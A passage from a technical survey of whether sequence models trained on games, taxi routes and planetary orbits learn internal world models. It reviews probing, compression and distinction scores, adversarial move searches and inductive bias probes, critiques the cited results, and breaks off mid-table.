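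The neurons also affect the network's predictions in the way their trees describe, at least partly. For each playable square, Singh and colleagues picked two patterns that make it legal, for example one along a diagonal and one along a row. They switched off the neurons tied to one pattern and measured how often the square's probability fell below a tenth of its original value. Away from the centre of the board, this happened in 34% of positions where the targeted pattern made the move legal, and in 8% of positions where the other pattern did. The neurons are specific to their patterns, but in most positions the network could find the move without them.

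Most of this is compatible with a world model. The rules of Othello define legal moves by a list of local patterns, so having a neuron for each pattern is close to how a programmer would write a program that checks all squares at once. The neurons' conditions also depend on the board state rather than the move history. This supports a two-stage account in which the earlier layers compute the board state and the fifth to seventh layers use it to find legal moves.

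The objection is stronger against the first stage, where rules like the one for A4 are only approximately right and apply to one place on the board. But any eight-layer solution has to combine many pieces of evidence in parallel, as the Mess3 transformers did. A network that relies on shortcuts can still have a model in the sense of a readable state that it uses, because that definition does not require any particular method of computing the state. Shortcuts do make errors in unusual positions more likely, and the probes' accuracy on ordinary random games is little evidence about such positions.

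Singh and colleagues' decision trees explain fewer than half of the neurons in the sixth layer, and they fit the earlier layers less well. The researchers also mention evidence for circuits that carry changes of ownership forward from move to move without following local rules. The network may therefore combine shortcuts with a more general method.

Cao and colleagues examined the transitions directly by giving Othello-GPT games that contained an illegal move. Linear probes on the activations could tell legal moves from illegal ones, and could tell whether an illegal move was on an occupied square, failed to trap a disc or was out of turn. They also built a detector that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next, since the shift after an illegal move tends to be smaller than is normal for that point in the game. Given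 one illegal and one legal move, the detector ranked them correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cao and colleagues did not test whether the network uses this information about legality.

### Other architectures, chess and mazes

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. All of them, including the versions pretrained on ordinary text, chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time after training on the full synthetic set.

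The models did much worse when they had to generate two moves. Error rates for the versions without earlier text training rose to between 2.8% and 5.5% on synthetic games, and to between 22% and 28% on championship games. Yuan and Søgaard conclude that tests of a single move miss the deeper planning that the game requires. The result for synthetic games is strange, because after a legal first move the model faces another ordinary position from random play, where it should again be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. Errors accumulating over two moves can't explain rates this high, so the cause may lie in how the models produced the two moves rather than in what they had learned about the board.

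Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models' internal representations. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's and measured the similarity after mapping, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. With matched training pairs from synthetic games, the scores were between 0.74 and 0.93. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than probing provides.

That conclusion goes too far. The compared models were trained on only 20,000 games, and when that many synthetic games were used, their next move was illegal 24% to 38% of the time. The models therefore did not share an accurate representation of the board. Two models could also agree because both represent the latest move or the stage of the game. Probes and edits are more informative here because they target the board itself.

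Li and colleagues took the idea for their Othello research from Shubham Toshniwal and others, who trained language models on chess transcripts in 2021. Those models learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy, which suggested that they tracked the board, but the researchers did not look for a board state in the activations. Adam Karvonen did so in 2024 and found one that linear probes could read, along with an estimate of the players' skill.

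Skill is not part of the position, but estimating it from earlier moves can help a network predict the next move in games between people, because strong and weak players choose different moves from the same board. Estimating skill would not help with the random games used to train the synthetic Othello-GPT, since the moves there depend only on the rules. In the same year, Michael Ivanitskiy, Alex Spies and colleagues reported linearly structured representations of mazes in transformers that had learned to solve them.

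All these networks have an advantage over models trained on ordinary text, because each trained on one kind of sequence in which nearly every token changes a small, exactly defined state. In ordinary text, many tokens are unrelated to any particular state, the facts are often incomplete or false, and the same weights must handle thousands of different situations. The game experiments show that next-token training can produce a state representation that the network uses, but we need separate evidence to tell whether it does so in a general-purpose model.

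### Changing the rules

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, used somewhat more varied data, training transformers the size of Othello-GPT on two games at once. One variant, NoMidFlip, changes the colour of only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. Another, DelFlank, removes trapped discs and lets a player move to any empty square next to one of their own discs. A third, Iago, keeps Othello's rules but scrambles the tokens, so that each token stands for a different square.

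The main findings about Othello-GPT held for all the games. Linear probes could read whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty", and adding a probe's direction to the activations changed the predicted moves as expected. In a network trained on two games, probes trained on one game could edit the other's board almost as well as that game's own probes, so the network had not built a separate board representation for each game.

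Iago is the cleanest test of whether the network's encoding of the board depends on the tokens. The directions for standard Othello and for Iago initially seemed unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03, but a single rotation at each layer raised it to 0.98. Rotation can raise the similarity of random directions only to about 0.68. The network had apparently learned the same structure for both games, in different orientations.

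A network trained on both Othello and NoMidFlip can't always determine from a transcript which game is being played. Until a move traps at least three discs in a line, the same moves are legal in both games and lead to the same board. After that, the boards may differ, but the moves can stay legal in both games for some time. The best prediction is then a weighted average over the two games. Chawla and colleagues found that the network uses a shared representation for squares on which the games agree and separate representations for squares on which they are likely to disagree.

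They traced the choice between the games to a few components in the fourth and fifth layers. Before any move had revealed which game was being played, 48% of the probability on moves legal in only one of the two games was on standard Othello's moves. Pushing these components towards standard Othello raised the share to 68%, and pushing them towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. Editing another attention head in the fifth layer in the same way, as a control, had no effect.

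The result was different for Othello and DelFlank. Some transcripts remain legal in both games after many moves, but random DelFlank play almost never produces them. In 20 million DelFlank games, Chawla and colleagues expect about 19 to still be legal in Othello at move 10, and at most one after move 12. On such transcripts, probes for the Othello board were about 99% accurate at the fifth layer and probes for the DelFlank board about 67%. The same DelFlank probes were highly accurate on ordinary DelFlank games.

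When the researchers pushed the second layer's activations towards DelFlank, the accuracy of the DelFlank probes rose from 67% to 77%. The network could therefore track the DelFlank board, but it largely failed to do so where the training data made Othello far more likely. Dropping the second board barely increases next-token loss, because sequences on which it would improve the predictions hardly ever occur in training.

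## Testing whether a sequence model's continuations fit one consistent world

Probes and edits test a network's internal state one position at a time. They can succeed even if the network treats the same position differently depending on the moves that led to it, as one Othello network does. To find such inconsistencies, researchers compare a network's predictions over many sequences. This requires the true rules and the network's predicted probabilities, but not its activations.

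### Worlds as finite automata

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats the world as a deterministic finite automaton, in which each token is either illegal in the current state or leads to exactly one next state. In Othello, for example, the states are positions and the tokens are moves.

Let $L_W(q)$ be the set of all continuations that the rules allow from state $q$, and $L_m(s)$ the set of all continuations that the model could generate after sequence $s$. The model recovers the world if

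$$L_m(s)=L_W(q)\quad\text{for every state }q\text{ and every sequence }s\text{ that leads to }q.$$

This definition concerns whole continuations, but a model that always predicts exactly which next tokens are legal also satisfies it because, as noted earlier, exact next-token predictions determine which longer continuations are legal.

A model can almost always be right about the next token without coming close to recovering the world. Vafa and colleagues show this with a version of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and nobody wins. A move is illegal only if its column is full. Suppose a model gives each column a probability of 1/7 regardless of the moves so far. With 1,000 rows, a column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs and is full in only one of these 1,001 cases. No column is full in $(1000/1001)^7\approx99.3\%$ of states, so in those states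 every move the model can make is legal.

Longer continuations can reveal that a model fails to distinguish two states. Suppose column 3 has room for two more discs on one Connect 4 board and five on another. All seven moves are legal on both boards, but playing column 3 three times in a row is legal only on the second. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, for any two states of an automaton with no redundant states, some continuation is legal from one but not the other. Vafa and colleagues define the boundary between two states as the set of continuations that both states allow until the last token, which only one allows. The boundary can be hard to find by chance. For one pair of Connect 4 boards, the shortest separating continuation has 4 moves, but about $8.8\times10^{27}$ sequences of 29 moves fail to separate them.

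### Compression and distinction

The compression score tests whether a model treats two routes to the same state alike. A trained network gives every token some positive probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a token as accepted only if its probability is above a threshold, usually 0.01. The test has three steps:

1. Choose a state and two different sequences that lead to it.
2. Sample 30 complete continuations from the model after the first sequence, using only accepted tokens.
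3. Check every token of these continuations after the second sequence. The pair fails if the model rejects even one.

The score is the share of pairs that pass.

The distinction scores use sequences $s_1$ and $s_2$ that lead to different states $q_1$ and $q_2$. Let $B_W$ be the true boundary, meaning the minimal continuations that are legal from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$, and let $B_m$ be the corresponding boundary according to the model. Then

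$$\text{recall}=\frac{|B_W\cap(L_m(s_1)\setminus L_m(s_2))|}{|B_W|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|B_m\cap(L_W(q_1)\setminus L_W(q_2))|}{|B_m|}.$$

Distinction recall is the share of real differences that the model captures, and distinction precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. Neither the compression test nor the distinction test is enough alone. For example, the Connect 4 model that ignores the board treats all sequences alike, so its compression is perfect but its distinction recall is zero.

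### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these scores to transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way street segments, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. Each training sequence consists of the origin, the destination, the turns and an end token. The state is therefore the current intersection and the destination.

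The first of three training sets contained 2.9 million shortest paths between the pickup and drop-off points of real rides. The second contained 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, computed after adding random traffic delays to the streets. The third contained 91 million random walks, each labelled with the place where it ended.

All three networks looked excellent on the usual tests. On new origins and destinations, between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. The other scores were much lower:

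| Training routes | Legal top prediction | Location probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network told different states apart almost perfectly but passed the compression test for only half the states. When Vafa and colleagues limited this test to a single next token, the network scored 100%.

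They then tested whether the networks could handle detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn, always leaving a way to reach the destination in time. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
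| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

This seems to be the experiment that Quanta Magazine described as blocking 1% of Manhattan's streets, though the researchers overrode turns rather than closing streets. A driver with a map could easily adjust to such detours. The shortest-path network's training data contained no routes with wrong turns, and the network apparently had no map it could use to reroute.

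Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. They sampled routes for 6,400 pairs of intersections and had an algorithm trace them, using real streets wherever possible. When a route made an impossible turn, the algorithm added the false street that let the route continue for longest. The random-walk network's map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. As a control, the researchers mislabelled random turns in valid routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so randomly mislabelled turns don't explain the network's map.

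### Othello and the variety of the training data

The two Othello-GPT networks scored very differently on the same measures. The one trained on random games had a compression score of 0.98, a distinction precision of 0.99 and a distinction recall of 1.00. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When random legal moves replaced 10% of the networks' choices, the network trained on random games still produced valid games 97% of the time, compared with only 5% for the one trained on championship games.

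The championship network's compression score may be somewhat unfair. Earlier moves reveal the players' skill, so even a perfect predictor of championship games could give different probabilities to the same move on the same board. If a move has a probability of 1.2% after one opening and 0.8% after another, the pair of openings fails the test. This doesn't explain the network's illegal moves after detours.

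Vafa and colleagues conclude that networks recover more structure from random data than from real-world data. In Othello, the random set was also more than a hundred times larger, so its size may explain some of the difference. The taxi results are better evidence that variety matters. The noisy shortest paths contained 14 times as many tokens as the plain ones and were used to train a much larger network, but compression was no better. Random walks take each street at an intersection about equally often, whereas efficient routes rarely include what follows an inefficient turn. A network can therefore predict efficient routes well without learning the streets they avoid.

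### A good map and a lost taxi

A network can make illegal turns because it has a bad map, or because it has a good map but loses track of where it is. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internals of the random-walk network and found that its illegal turns came mostly from losing track of its location.

They computed the network's average activations at each intersection and used them to identify the taxi's current location, with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections. They also "teleported" the taxi by subtracting the direction for its current intersection from the network's activations and adding the direction for one next to the destination. For 94% of the intersections tested, the network then chose the correct turn from the new location to the destination in more than half of the trials. Linear probes also predicted which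 intersection each legal turn would lead to, with 89% accuracy at intersections left out of the probes' training.

The network's activations also encode the direction of the destination. Removing this "compass" cut the share of long trips that reached the destination from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of turns were still legal. The network's ability to choose legal turns is therefore separate from its ability to find its way to a destination.

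The network stores about 4,500 intersections in a space of roughly 244 dimensions, so their directions overlap. On unusual rides, the signal for the true location weakens, and noise can make another intersection's signal stronger. This is often harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. But if the two intersections allow different turns, the taxi may drive where there is no street.

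The rides used to reconstruct the map were very unusual, with origins and destinations typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. States at least 60 moves into a ride and still at least 20 from the destination made up 0.1% of training states and 5.4% of test states, but accounted for 57% of the illegal turns. This also weakens the noise control, because randomly relabelled turns don't reproduce the pattern of errors from a network that has lost track of its location. Such a network will make a run of turns that fits another part of the city, and the algorithm could fit them by drawing a false street to that place.

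Beckmann and colleagues found something similar in the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined, the network had the right location at the end of both routes, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures came later, during the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination, compression fell from 0.98 for the nearest destinations to 0.17 for the farthest.

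Constantly reinforcing the correct location raised compression from 0.52 to 0.69, so tracking errors explain part of the shortfall but perhaps not all of it. The compression score shows that the network's behaviour fits no single map, but the network could still contain an accurate one. There is less evidence of such a map in the two shortest-path networks, where probes predicted the destinations of legal turns only 24% and 12% of the time and teleporting seldom worked.

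Beckmann and colleagues also give an example of a high compression score that means very little. Early in training, a smaller network scored 0.40, although only 1.8% of its long rides stayed on real streets. A network can score well by producing the same wrong continuations after two routes to the same place.

### Acceptance thresholds and limited memory

An obvious objection to the scores is that they depend on an arbitrary threshold. Vafa and colleagues tried several, with these results for the random-walk network:

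| Threshold | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

They say that their conclusions are stable because no threshold gives a perfect result on all three scores. None does, but at 0.0001 the network comes fairly close, and the paper's description, "very far from recovering the true street map", no longer seems a good one. The conclusion about the shortest-path networks is much more robust, because their distinction recall did not exceed 0.34 at any of these thresholds.

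The all-or-nothing rule also makes the compression score lower than the pass rate for individual continuations. If each continuation independently had a 97.7% chance of passing, a pair would pass all 30 only half the time, because $0.977^{30}\approx0.50$. A score of 0.50 could therefore come from a network that fails on about one continuation in 43. Long routes do need this kind of reliability, but the score is easy to misread as meaning that half of the map is wrong.

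A more fundamental objection is that no predictor with limited memory could pass an exact test. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) proves a result of this kind for a family of finite automata. A learner with modest memory can avoid generating invalid strings if it may omit a very large number of valid ones, but identifying the automaton exactly takes exponential memory. Nixon (2026) suggests a fairer standard in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*. The paper merges histories that no controller with a given amount of memory could tell apart, and proves that this gives a unique smallest model for such controllers. By that standard, a predictor with limited memory has to make only the distinctions it could use.

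These results are a good reason not to require perfection, but they don't explain the taxi scores. Limited memory should make a network merge different states, which would lower its distinction scores. The random-walk network instead distinguished states almost perfectly but treated some identical ones as different. The map also isn't large for a network with 1.5 billion parameters. The random-walk data don't explain these errors either. The two routes in each pair have the same length, and once the current intersection, the destination and the number of turns so far are known, the rest of a random walk doesn't depend on the earlier route. A perfect predictor would therefore pass the compression test at any threshold.

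### Searching for moves that break the model

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the threshold by testing something simpler, whether an opponent who plays only legal moves can make the network play an illegal one. A model is "sound" if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence, so one counterexample refutes soundness. The test doesn't check whether the model would accept every legal move.

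They trained 24 chess networks with 86 million parameters each, using six sets of games and four training objectives. The network plays Black and always picks its most probable move. The opponent plays White. In the most effective attack, the opponent looks one move ahead and picks the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to some illegal reply:

$$a^*=\arg\max_{a\ \text{legal}}\ \max_{b\ \text{illegal after }a}M(b\mid s,a),$$

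where $s$ is the game so far and $M$ is the network's predicted probability. Each network played 1,000 games from different openings taken from its training data.

None of the networks was sound. For example, the network trained by next-token prediction on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of games against this opponent, 67% against an opponent who moved at random, and 17% when White played the moves to which the network gave the highest probability. Networks trained on large datasets chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games, so accuracy on those games is a poor guide to performance against an adversarial opponent. Vafa and colleagues made their hardest detours by choosing the legal move to which the network gave the lowest probability, but this method was usually only about as effective as random moves at causing illegal moves.

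The attack succeeded less often against networks trained on more data. Against a network trained on 16 million human games with ordinary next-token prediction, it succeeded in slightly under 40% of games, far less often than against the network trained on random games. This seems to contradict the Othello and taxi results, but the human-game network had an advantage because it started from familiar openings. When games began with 20 random moves instead, the attack succeeded in 67% of them, and with 60 random moves it succeeded in 86%. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a network trained on good play steers games back towards familiar positions. It may also win sooner, which would leave the opponent fewer chances.

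Training networks to spread their probability evenly over all legal moves did not make them reliable over a whole game. Many of them broke down suddenly after move 150, the length of the longest games in training. This is a failure of soundness, but it may have little to do with chess. Networks of this type learn a separate vector for each position in the sequence, and the vectors for positions beyond that length were never trained.

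Balogh and Jelasity also question whether the networks use the board that probes can read. An opponent that tried to confuse the probe was not very effective at forcing illegal moves. Of the illegal moves it did force from the network trained on 10 million random games, 86% were also illegal on the probe's board. In those cases, the probe had apparently read enough of the board to rule the move out, but the network played it anyway. However, the probes read only the last layer, and the chess networks may use the board in earlier layers, as Othello-GPT does.

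### Predicting more than the next token

If next-token training leaves a network's continuations inconsistent, training it to predict further ahead might help. In multi-token prediction, the network predicts several future tokens from the same internal state, which should lead it to represent histories with the same future similarly.

In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) show that multi-token prediction can also create false connections. They trained a tiny linear model on two paths, A→C→E and B→D→E. Because C and D both lead to E, two-token prediction also strengthened the model's link from A to D, which never occurs in the data.

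On the shortest-path taxi data, multi-token prediction barely changed compression, which was 0.108 with one token, 0.119 with four and 0.114 with eight. These differences are about the size of the standard error. Distinction precision fell from 0.357 to about 0.295. Zhong and colleagues then added losses that tie each prediction to the internal state the network later reaches and to the embedding of the target token. This raised compression to at most 0.143, which is still very low.

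In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the random-walk data for six passes instead of one. Multi-token prediction again left compression almost unchanged, at 0.64 compared with 0.65 for next-token prediction. But it helped with detours, raising the share of valid routes from 85% to 95% when random turns replaced 75% of the network's choices.

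Teoh and colleagues' method, NextLat, trains a small extra network to predict the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next token. This is close to the consistency loss in EfficientZero, with tokens in place of actions. They prove that if the next-token predictions and these state predictions are both exact, the internal state must be a belief state, meaning it contains everything needed to predict the whole future. This follows because one can read the next token's probabilities from the state, update the state for that token and repeat. Ordinary next-token training doesn't guarantee that a transformer's internal state is a belief state.

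NextLat had the highest compression in their tests, at 0.71, and matched multi-token prediction on detours. But when Beckmann and colleagues scored the released networks with the original benchmark's code, the gap between NextLat (0.556) and next-token prediction (0.523) was smaller. They found a clearer benefit in tracking location on long rides, where the NextLat network was wrong on 0.24% of steps and the next-token network on 0.56%. Predicting internal states therefore seems more promising than predicting extra tokens, but neither has come close to producing a fully consistent model of Manhattan.

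### General-purpose language models

Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on a seating puzzle with three people and three seats. The state is the set of arrangements that are still possible after statements such as "A is in seat 1". GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements determined the full arrangement, but its compression score was 0.21. Given two equivalent descriptions of a situation, it often accepted a further statement after one and rejected it after the other. The paper says that no model scored above 40%, but its results include a score of 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 110B. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

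*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) gave large language models examples from automata with only three states. The models did worse than n-gram predictors, which only count short runs of tokens. Small transformers trained for it can learn to infer larger automata from examples, so the architecture doesn't explain the failure.

In *World Agent* (September 2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested whether eight language models could keep an explicit world state consistent. In one part, the models had to turn the events of a continuous story into correct changes of state, in an order that respected time and causation. In the other, they saw only part of the world and had to predict how it would develop while pursuing a goal. Scores fell steadily as the researchers supplied less of the world's structure in advance, and every model did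 worst at checking causal relations. Getting individual changes right did not ensure that the events fitted together. The benchmark measures how well a model maintains a written record, not whether its next-token predictions imply a single world. A model could fail to maintain the record even if its activations held the facts it needed.

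## Testing what a pretrained sequence model carries over to new tasks

Compression and distinction scores measure a network's performance on the task it was trained on. Someone who understands gravity can predict where a planet will be next and also work out the force on it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test whether a pretrained network's knowledge can be reused in this way. They fine-tune the network, continuing its training on a small amount of data for a new task, and then examine how it generalises.

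### Inductive bias probes

Many functions fit a small set of examples equally well. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of these functions over others. If a network has learned to track the state of a game, it should tend to learn functions of that state.

An inductive bias probe checks this with many tiny datasets. For each dataset, Vafa and colleagues flip a coin for every state and give each input the label of the state it leads to. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained network on 100 labelled inputs and record its predictions for other inputs. They do this for 100 datasets and calculate two scores:

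$$\text{R-IB}=P\big(\hat m_D(X)=\hat m_D(X')\mid \phi(X)=\phi(X')\big),$$
$$\text{D-IB}=1-P\big(\hat m_D(X)=\hat m_D(X')\mid \phi(X)\neq\phi(X')\big).$$

Here $\phi(X)$ is the state that input $X$ leads to, and $\hat m_D(X)$ is the prediction for $X$ from the network fine-tuned on dataset $D$. R-IB measures whether the network respects the state, meaning that it makes similar predictions for inputs that lead to the same state. D-IB measures whether its predictions distinguish inputs that lead to different states.

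For example, a walker starts at position 1 on a track and can step right (R), step left (L) or stay (S). The inputs R and RS both lead to position 2, while RR and RRS both lead to position 3. There are four ways to label these two positions with 0 or 1. Suppose that there is one dataset for each, and that the fine-tuned networks make these predictions:

| Labels of positions 2 and 3 | R | RS | RR | RRS |
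|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The only mistake is the prediction for RS in the third row. Each row has two pairs of inputs in the same position, and the predictions agree for 7 of these 8 pairs, so R-IB is 0.875. Each row also has four pairs in different positions. The predictions agree for 10 of these 16 pairs, so D-IB is $1-0.625=0.375$.

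A perfect learner would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5, because two different states get the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect for both. Neither score means much alone, because a network that always gives the same answer has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0, while one that guesses at random has a perfect D-IB but a poor R-IB.

### Planetary orbits

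Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn that law.

A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained to predict the next positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. Each coordinate was divided into 7,000 bins, which turned the positions into 20 billion tokens. The model's predictions were very accurate, with a squared error one step ahead about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumed the planets had not moved.

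The transformer did much worse on the inductive bias probe. Because the state of a solar system is continuous, the researchers used a version of the probe that compares the transformer with a simple model given the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities. After fine-tuning, the transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

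They also tested the law of gravity directly. The force between a star and a planet is

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the star, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on 1% of the force vectors in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. To find out what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits the data. They ran the search on five samples of 1,000 predictions each, which they call galaxies:

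| Sample | Recovered law |
|---|---|
| 1 | $F\propto\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\big/\left(\frac1r+m_2\right)$ |
| 2 | $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $F\propto\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $F\propto\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $F\propto\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of these formulas don't contain the distance. As a control, the researchers ran the same search on predictions from a simple model that was given the true state, and the search recovered Newton's law from all five samples. They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it uses a different law for each subset of the data.

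The evidence that the transformer failed to learn Newton's law is stronger than the evidence that it learned five other laws. All five samples come from the same fine-tuned network. If its predictions don't follow any simple formula, the search may find a different poor fit each time.

The test also depends on a planet's mass, which the training data barely reveal. The force is proportional to the mass, but the mass has almost no effect on the orbit, so tracking it would do little to improve next-token prediction. Vafa and colleagues partly address this by including the force at two moments of each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, which leaves only the distance to account for. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses. The law recovered from that model was $F\propto m_1/e^r$, which is still wrong, although the force at least weakens with distance.

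Three general-purpose language models did poorly on a smaller version of the test. For each of five solar systems, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received 450 positions and the size of the force at ten of them. They had to supply the missing numbers without being told that these were forces. Most of their answers were far off. All three models date from 2025, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.

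### Grouping states by their legal next moves

Vafa and colleagues also used the probe on Othello and on a track like the one in the example. On the track, scores were high with two positions and fell as the number of positions rose to five. The table shows results on the five-position track and on Othello for a transformer, an LSTM (an older recurrent network) and Mamba-2 (a newer architecture that also carries a running state). "Untrained" means that fine-tuning started from random weights.

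| Network | Track R-IB | Track D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

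The pretrained Othello networks all chose a legal move at least 99% of the time, but pretraining did not improve the transformer's R-IB on Othello and lowered its D-IB. One possible reason is that all the Othello inputs came from 210 orderings of the same ten opening moves. Inputs with the same moves in a different order often lead to the same board, and even an untrained transformer can easily learn to check which moves are present.

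Pretraining helped with three other tasks that depend on the board. For example, the transformer judged which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy with pretraining and 75% without it. Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better probe scores did better on these tasks, but they report the correlations without their signs. The correlations calculated from the published scores are negative for all three tasks, largely because an untrained recurrent network had the highest combined probe score, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), and was among the worst at the tasks. The paper therefore doesn't show that better probe scores predict better transfer.

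If these networks don't generalise by the true state, they may use a coarser one. Two different Othello boards can allow exactly the same moves, and a network trained only to name a legal move can treat them alike. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted boards often contained errors but still allowed the same moves as the true ones. They then calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves, where the pretrained transformer scored 0.46, and for pairs with different legal moves, where it scored 0.63. The gap was in the same direction for all five architectures they tested, in Othello and on the track.

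Similarity between states could explain some of this gap. On a track with five positions, the middle three all allow the same moves, but they are also closer together on average than other pairs of positions. A network that confused neighbouring positions would produce the same pattern. Othello boards with the same legal moves may also have more discs in common than boards with different legal moves.

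MuZero's training similarly lets it merge states that have the same value and call for the same moves. Each system may keep only the distinctions its objective rewards. This is an interpretation, since these experiments did not compare the two.

The parallel is also loose because both objectives take later steps into account. Positions 2 and 3 on the track allow the same moves now, but after one step left, only the walker who started at 3 can go left again.

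Later predictions help a network keep facts that it doesn't need for predicting the next token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) separates the training signal behind a feature at a given position in the sequence into three parts. The first comes from predicting the next token, and the second from later predictions that use attention to read from that position. The third arises because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position also tends to appear at others.

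In an Othello transformer, the first source did not measurably help the network represent squares that did not affect the next legal moves, but the other two sources did. Probes read these squares less accurately than the rest. On this account, grouping by legal moves is a bias in what the network represents well, but the network still keeps some information about these squares.

There is also evidence that programs trained on rewards can do well with a poor model. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested TD-MPC2, a control program that, like MuZero, predicts rewards and values without reconstructing its observations. It learned two simple balancing tasks from images and earned high rewards, even though its predicted internal states soon diverged from those it computed from the actual observations. Its rewards fell sharply when the researchers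 removed its reward, value and policy networks and planned with its dynamics alone.

### Kepler's model and Newton's model

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the orbital failure to design choices in the original experiment. The first is the division of space into 7,000 bins. Each bin has its own token, whose vector starts random, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are next to each other. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read the coordinates from the released network's token vectors, the fit had an $R^2$ of only 0.86, where 1 is perfect, and circular orbits came out as four blurred clouds.

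They measured the effect of the number of bins in a simpler experiment with sine waves. For $V$ bins and $D$ training tokens, the error in the learned map followed

$$1-R^2\approx0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}.$$

Doubling the number of bins therefore makes the error about 2.5 times larger, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to compensate.

Liu and colleagues made three changes:

1. They gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of tokens, though using fewer bins also improved the map.
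2. They added random noise to the past positions during training. Without it, small errors built up when the network generated an orbit, and the planet often fell into the sun or flew away.
3. They varied how many past positions the network could use, going down to only two.

With the first two changes, the network predicted orbits well but did not represent forces precisely. That required the third. The table shows how well linear probes could read the gravitational force and the parameters of the orbit's ellipse:

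| Past positions available | $R^2$ for force | $R^2$ for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
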